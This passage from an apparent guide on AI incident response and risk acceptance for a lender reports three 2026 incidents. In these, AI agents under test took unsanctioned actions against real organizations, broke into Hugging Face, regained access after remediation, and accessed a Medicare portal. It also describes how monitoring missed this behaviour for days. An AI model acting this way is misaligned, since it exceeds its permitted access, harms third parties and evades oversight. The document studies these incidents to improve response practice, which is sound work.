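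Three incidents from 2026 have unusually full public timelines. All three happened during training or testing, not in a deployed product, so they don't show how often agents cause similar incidents in ordinary use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caused one of the three incidents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in which it deliberately gave the agents open internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the other two incidents, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program.

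| | AISI's test | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Cybersecurity test | OpenAI's internal evaluation | OpenAI's internal training and evaluation |
| Onset | 25 July | 10 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| The agents' operator noticed | 28 July | 19 July | By 12 August |
| The affected organization noticed | A volunteer had refused the malicious code | In the week of 13 July | Only after OpenAI's email |
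| Containment | Within an hour of the alert | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July | Repair of the portal under way by 14 September |
| Notice to those affected | Before the report came out | By 21 July | 10 September |

AISI contained the incident one hour after the alert, but the alert came three days after the first unsanctioned action. It came from general security monitoring, and AISI acknowledges that a monitor built to watch the test itself could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The lender should record the time to containment from both the onset and the alert. AISI also worked with GitHub, where the agents had been active, to remove what they had left behind. This was part of containment because later agents had found and reused some of it.

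OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team saw agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, but the people in charge didn't know what the earlier observations meant. Tests resumed, and by 8 July agents had regained access. The response dealt with the outage and one route of access but not with the agents' behaviour. Before the lender restarts a system, someone should review all its earlier events, including those closed as harmless.

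Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. By then the company had closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and informed the police. In the disclosure, it advised users to replace their access tokens, which they could do without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI (2026) confirmed its part in the incident five days later.

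AI analysis let Hugging Face's investigators reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safety filters on the commercial models they tried first blocked the work because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator's material from an attacker's, so the investigators switched to an openly available model on their own machines. A lender that plans to use AI for investigations should test it on old attack records beforehand.

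### When to tell people, and what to tell them

The Medicare case shows the risk of late notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Nine days passed between the email and the prime minister's office learning of it. Throughout that time, someone else could have found and used the same weakness.

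Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before sending the notice. After four weeks of waiting, the notice was still inaccurate. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Waiting can still be reasonable, because early notices are often wrong and frequent false alarms teach people to ignore them.

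Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach on its own, which strengthens the argument for early notice. He concluded that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI has since told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

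When the lender should tell people depends on whether they can act on the news. If a thief may have changed a customer's payee account, she needs a phone call within minutes, because she can still warn her bank. The 8,000 applicants in the look-back can do little until re-scoring is finished. An immediate letter would worry thousands whose decisions were right, and a day or two later the lender can tell each affected person exactly what it got wrong. If re-scoring would take weeks, the lender should send a general letter first.

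A notice should contain:

- what happened and between which dates
- which of the recipient's data, money or decisions it affected
- what the lender has done and what the recipient should do now
- what the lender doesn't know yet, and when it will write again
- a named contact who can correct a mistake in the notice.

To notify an organization, the lender should send an email and also phone a named person to ask for confirmation. It should agree on these contacts with its suppliers in advance.

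### Reports to authorities

Most of the lender's events don't have to be reported to any authority. These are the main duties that might apply:

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Report goes to | In effect | Covers the lender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | In practice from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | Yes, for the scoring model |
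| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | No |
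| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after the organization becomes aware; people at high risk without undue delay | Data protection authority, and the people at high risk | 25 May 2018 | Yes, for its EU business |
| US Safeguards Rule | Unauthorized acquisition of unencrypted data on at least 500 customers | 30 days after discovery | Federal Trade Commission | 13 May 2024 | Yes, if it isn't a bank |

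Article 73 counts four results as serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The last could cover the approval gap if the lender finds that the scoring model broke anti-discrimination law. The provider may send an incomplete report and add to it later. Until it has told the authority, the provider must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could hide the cause, which is another reason to save a copy of the faulty model.

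The false answer about postponed payments wouldn't trigger any of these duties, although the lender still owes its customers a correction. Emailing one customer's statement to a stranger is a personal data breach under the GDPR, and the lender would have 72 hours to report it unless it is unlikely to put her at risk. The Safeguards Rule wouldn't require a report, because its threshold is 500 customers. US states have their own breach laws with different deadlines, and many require companies to notify the affected customers.

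California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers of the largest models. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than $10^{26}$ computing operations in training. A lender that rents such a model isn't its developer, so the supplier could report an incident to the state without telling the lender. The supply contract should therefore require the supplier to notify the lender directly within a fixed time.

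These laws leave gaps even for developers. California's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it may not cover an agent that reads non-public statistics on a government portal. Australia had no specific duty to report such incidents either. In November 2026 its government accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider reporting with fixed deadlines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

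## Closing an event and monitoring the risk that was accepted

The lender had repaired its assistant by Tuesday evening, and then wrote to the 340 customers who had received the wrong answer about postponed payments. Before closing the event, the lender needs evidence that the fault is gone and that no customer is still losing money because of it.

### Conditions for closing

| Condition | Enough to close | Not enough |
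|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the cause, or the record states that they don't | The wrong answer returns in a test environment when an engineer cuts the documents short again | The fault stopped after the repair |
| The repair works on the original cases | All 340 questions get right answers | The question that raised the event gets a right answer |
| The repair works on new cases | Other customers' questions on the topic get right answers | Rewordings by the engineer who made the repair |
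| The lender has made good the harm | All 340 customers have a correction, and none owes interest because of the answer | The letters have gone out |
| The detector still works | It flags stored faulty answers as often as before | There are no new alerts |
| The person closing the event took no part in the repair | A second reviewer signs | The engineer's manager signs |

For a bias or drift event, the reviewer recomputes the approval ratio or the drift measure on applications that arrived after the repair, because there is no single case to retest.

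The best test of whether a fault caused the wrong answers is to restore it deliberately. If the wrong answers don't come back, something else may have fixed them, and that fix may stop working. If nobody finds the cause, for instance because a supplier changed its model without notice, the record should list what the engineers ruled out. The lender should then treat the event as an accepted risk, with an alarm and an end date, rather than as repaired.

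The correction for affected people also needs its own check. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on generative AI and agents. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework suggests that after such a system makes an error, the bank may identify everyone affected, assess each person's harm, and independently verify that the correction is complete. At the lender, that means checking a sample of the 340 accounts for interest that should have been removed.

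The person who closes an event needs more than independence. US bank regulators use the term *effective challenge* for critical review of a model, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for reviewers with expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. A junior analyst from another department might be independent but still approve whatever the engineers submit, because she lacks the expertise or standing to challenge them.

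### When alerts stop but the fault doesn't

Suppose the detector's flags on late fees fall from 50 a week to 17 after a repair. The repair may have worked, but at least four other explanations are possible.

Someone may have raised the detector's threshold. As described earlier, a manager did this to shorten the review queue, and it would produce the same fall without repairing anything. Running 100 stored faulty answers through the detector would reveal the change, because the detector would flag about 63 of them instead of 80.

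The number of flags may fall because customers are asking the assistant fewer questions. The lender may have moved the late-fee page to the top of its website, or people may have given up on the assistant and started to phone. The reviewer should therefore look at flags per question as well as the number of flags.

The repair may also fix only the known cases. For example, if an engineer adds the correct late fee to the assistant's instructions, the assistant will answer all the original questions correctly but still get questions about other fees in the same document wrong.

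Finally, the alerts may have fallen by chance. If a topic averages five faults a week and an unlucky week with eleven raises an event, the next week will probably have about five whatever the engineers do. Comparing the weeks after the repair with the long-run average, instead of with the worst week, avoids crediting the repair with this drop.

### How much a run of clean cases proves

If reviewers check $n$ cases and find no recurrence, the fault may still occur at a low rate. The highest rate $p$ that is reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

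$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. After 1,500 clean cases, the lender can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.2%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single recurrence raises the requirement considerably:

| Recurrences found | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.2% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
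| 1 | 2,370 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 3,150 | 6,300 |

As with any repeated test, the reviewer has to fix the number of cases in advance instead of extending the check after each recurrence.

The assistant gets about 85 questions a day on postponed payments, so collecting 1,500 cases takes 18 days and collecting 3,000 takes five weeks. A retest of the original 340 questions with no errors supports only an upper limit of 0.9% on the error rate, which could still mean five wrong answers a week. The lender can reasonably close this event sooner than the statistics alone would justify, because the engineer found the cause and can switch the fault on and off. If the cause were unknown, the lender would have to rely almost entirely on the error-free run.

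The rule also assumes that the checked cases resemble future ones and that reviewers recognize the fault. If reviewers catch only 60% of faults, 1,500 apparently clean cases show only that the fault rate is below 0.33%, not below 0.2%. The rule is of little practical use for rare actions. If the agent handles 100 changes of payee account a month, collecting 3,000 clean cases would take two and a half years, so the lender should keep requiring staff approval instead of waiting for statistical proof.

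### Who may accept a risk

Suppose instead that 3 of the 340 answers are still wrong in the retest. The engineers find that the assistant sometimes leaves out the interest when a customer asks about postponing two payments at once. A proper repair requires a new document search and will take until the end of August.

Three errors are too few to base a decision on, since they are compatible with 1 to 15 wrong answers a week. The engineers therefore run four weeks of older questions through the assistant in a test environment. It gets 20 of 2,380 wrong, or about 5 a week, with a 95% interval of 3 to 8.

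The assistant's owner shouldn't decide alone whether to accept this risk. Her budget pays for the repair, while customers bear the harm from wrong answers, so she has an incentive to accept the risk. Compliance has the opposite incentive, because it pays nothing for the repair and may take the blame for an error. The Federal Reserve's guidance likewise warns of conflicts of interest between groups that develop models and groups that validate them. At the lender, the owner proposes accepting the risk, compliance records its agreement or objection, and an executive responsible for both the costs and the customers signs the acceptance.

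The signature establishes who is accountable inside the company, but it doesn't make the wrong answers lawful. Legal 500 notes that the OCC's framework specifically flags hallucinations "concerning fees, rates, account status, or policies" and treats inaccurate statements to customers as a matter of consumer compliance. Similarly, no executive can accept a risk of illegal discrimination on an applicant's behalf.

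An error rate means little unless it is compared with the alternative. Anthropic makes this comparison for the 17% miss rate of Claude Code's action classifier. It calls the classifier a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, and arguably a step back for those who approve every action carefully. The lender's alternative is to keep the topic switched off and have staff answer those questions.

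### The record for the assistant

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Customer assistant; supplier's model of 2 April, prompt 18, documents of 1 June |
| Fault | Omits the interest when a customer asks about postponing two payments |
| Cause | The document search sometimes returns only one of the two passages needed |
| Rate | 20 wrong in 2,380 test questions (0.8%), or about 5 a week; 95% interval 3 to 8 |
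| Harm | About $60 of unexpected interest for a customer who relies on the answer |
| People exposed | About 595 a week who ask about postponed payments |
| Compensating measures | Staff check every answer on the topic by the next working day, correct wrong ones with the customer, and cancel any interest |
| Alternative | Staff answer all these questions, which takes 50 hours a week; checking takes 20 |
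| Repair | New document search by 31 August; the assistant's owner is responsible |
| Reopens if | Staff confirm 11 or more wrong answers in a week; questions exceed 900 a week; checks fall more than a day behind; the model, prompt, documents or tools change; one customer loses more than $500 |
| Expires | 9 September; the topic then switches off unless someone renews the acceptance |
| Proposed by | The assistant's owner |
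| Challenged by | Head of compliance, who objected to weekly checks and obtained daily ones |
| Signed by | Chief operating officer, 9 June |

Accepting the risk saves about 30 hours of work a week, and the wrong answers would cost customers at most $300 a week even if nobody corrected them. That makes the acceptance defensible for three months. It needs an expiry date because a temporary acceptance easily becomes permanent. If the owner asks for a second renewal, the lender is in effect deciding never to repair the fault, and someone more senior should make that decision.

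### What the standards require

Five widely used texts deal with residual risk, and they differ most on who has to accept it.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary. According to the text reproduced by Mondaq, an organization can respond to a high-priority risk by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The framework also calls for documenting the residual risks to end users and to organizations that acquire the system. NIST is revising it, partly because the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

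NIST's SP 800-37, a 2018 framework for the security and privacy of federal information systems, is much more specific about the decision to accept risk. A senior official must authorize each system in writing and thereby accept its risk. That official can delegate the preparatory work but not the decision.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. They must then judge the residual risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices, has a similar two-level test, but it requires the manufacturer to set its criteria for acceptable risk beforehand.

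In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. In the new guidance, they acknowledge that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. For models that a bank urgently needs before validation is complete, they suggest limits on use or closer monitoring. But the guidance contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that non-compliance won't lead to supervisory criticism, although unsafe practices or violations of law still can.

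| Text | Who follows it | Who accepts the residual risk | Review after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Anyone who chooses to | Executive leadership is responsible for risk decisions | Continued monitoring |
| SP 800-37 | US federal agencies | One senior official, in person | By an end date, or continuously with set triggers |
| Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | The provider; no role named | Regular updates throughout the system's life, using monitoring data |
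| ISO 14971 | Makers of medical devices | The manufacturer, under a policy from top management | When data from production or use change the estimate |
| US bank guidance | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | No role named | Continued monitoring, scaled to the model's importance |

The lender would do well to require a personal signature, as in SP 800-37, and to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, as in ISO 14971. Without such criteria, people tend to accept whatever risk remains.

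Article 9 will apply to its scoring model from December 2027, and the argument for accepting the assistant's risk may not work there. If engineers could feasibly remove a risk through better design, saving 30 hours of staff time looks like a weak reason to leave it. Under ISO 14971, too, a manufacturer must find that further reduction isn't practicable before it may weigh a device's benefits against a residual risk that fails its criteria.

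The bank guidance excludes generative AI and agents, so even a large bank could apply it only to a scoring model. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announced a future request for information on banks' use of AI. The framework that the OCC (2026) issued in November partly fills the gap. It suggests scaling controls to the consequences of a failure rather than to technical sophistication, so a simple agent that can start transactions may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. It also describes assurance as evidence that controls continue to work, which is needed after someone signs a risk acceptance.

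The OCC's framework doesn't bind banks, and Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. But according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, carried by Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), US regulators have asked banks what keeps agents within their authority and how a bank can shut them down.

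### An alarm for five wrong answers a week

The weekly count will vary even if the accepted risk stays the same. For independent events that average 5 a week, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of a count of 11 or more:

$$P(X \ge 11) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{10} \frac{e^{-5}\,5^k}{k!} \approx 1.4\%$$

An alarm at 11 therefore sounds falsely about once in 73 weeks. If the average doubles to 10, the chance rises to 42% a week, and the alarm sounds after 2.4 weeks on average. Other limits give these figures:

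| Alarm sounds at | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to catch a rise to 10 | Weeks to catch a rise to 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 183 | 3.3 | 12.6 |
| 11 | 73 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 31 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 15 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Lowering the limit from 11 to 9 would spare four or five customers a wrong answer each time the rate doubled, but it would cause about three more false alarms a year. If a false alarm takes half a day to investigate and each wrong answer costs $60, the lower limit pays off only if the rate doubles about twice a year or more. At $5,000 per wrong answer, it would pay off easily. A cumulative sum chart detects slow rises better than any of these limits.

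An alarm can sound even when nothing has changed. The test estimated the rate at 3 to 8 a week. If the true rate was 8 from the start, an alarm set at 11 will sound about once every five weeks. The executive still has to reconsider in that case, because she accepted a rate of 5 a week.

The lender should also investigate a very low count. With an average of 5 wrong answers a week, a week with none should occur about once in 148 weeks. If staff report none, the most likely explanation is that someone has stopped checking, so the lender should plant a few known wrong answers and see whether staff catch them before treating the zero as an improvement.

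Counts suit frequent, minor harms. An accepted risk of one catastrophic payment in ten years would produce no useful weekly count, and the lender would have to monitor the safeguards instead, for example by testing every month that the system still blocks an unapproved payee change. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework makes a similar distinction, suggesting that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.)

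### Risks that outgrow their acceptance

A risk can double while the error rate stays the same. If a news story about rising rents raises the number of questions about postponed payments from 595 to 1,190 a week, the assistant will give about 10 wrong answers a week instead of about 5, still at a rate of 0.8%. A dashboard that shows only percentages won't show the increase. A count alone can hide a rising error rate, because if questions halve from 595 while the rate doubles, the count stays at about 5. The lender therefore has to track both the rate and the count. Similarly, the Federal Reserve's guidance for models that a bank considers immaterial is to watch for conditions that could make them material.

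Small risk acceptances also add up. Suppose different managers have signed twelve for the assistant, each allowing 5 wrong answers a week on one topic. Together they allow 60 a week, a total nobody has approved. The twelve acceptances may also rely on the same safeguard. If each requires staff to check 85 answers a day, together they need 34 hours of checking a day, or about five people. If that team checks poorly one week, the safeguard is weaker for all twelve.

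The Federal Reserve's bank guidance recommends assessing model risk in aggregate, including common data, common assumptions and anything else that could affect several models at once. The OCC's framework may help banks trace how one AI risk spreads to others, but it states that it implies no requirement to aggregate AI risk. For the lender, adding up the accepted risks is clearly worthwhile and takes almost no effort. One person should keep a list of all acceptances, with the total harm and the staff hours each relies on, and new acceptances should need a more senior signature once the total passes a set limit.

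The hardest change to notice is one that leaves the monitored numbers the same but invalidates the reasoning behind them. In July, the lender might give the assistant a tool to postpone payments itself. The assistant still makes five mistakes a week, so the alarm doesn't go off. But staff used to have a day to correct a wrong answer before the customer acted on it, and now the assistant changes her account immediately, so the record no longer describes the harm a mistake causes.

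This is why the record lists the model, prompt, documents and tools, and why a change to any of them reopens the acceptance. Steptoe reports a similar concern in the OCC's framework about validation generally, that a one-time check may not be enough when updates, prompts or suppliers change a system's behaviour. The lender can use software to enforce the reopening if it keeps a database of system changes, one of the actions in NIST's playbook that EPIC lists. When an engineer registers the new tool, the database finds every acceptance that names the assistant and blocks the release until someone has reviewed each one.

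Reopening does not always require a full new review. After a new model version, the engineers can rerun the 2,380 test questions overnight, and if about 20 answers are still wrong and the harm is unchanged, the executive can renew the acceptance the next day. The new tool needs more thought, because test questions cannot measure how much a wrong postponement would harm a customer. It is sensible to hold each postponement for staff approval until the new document search is ready.
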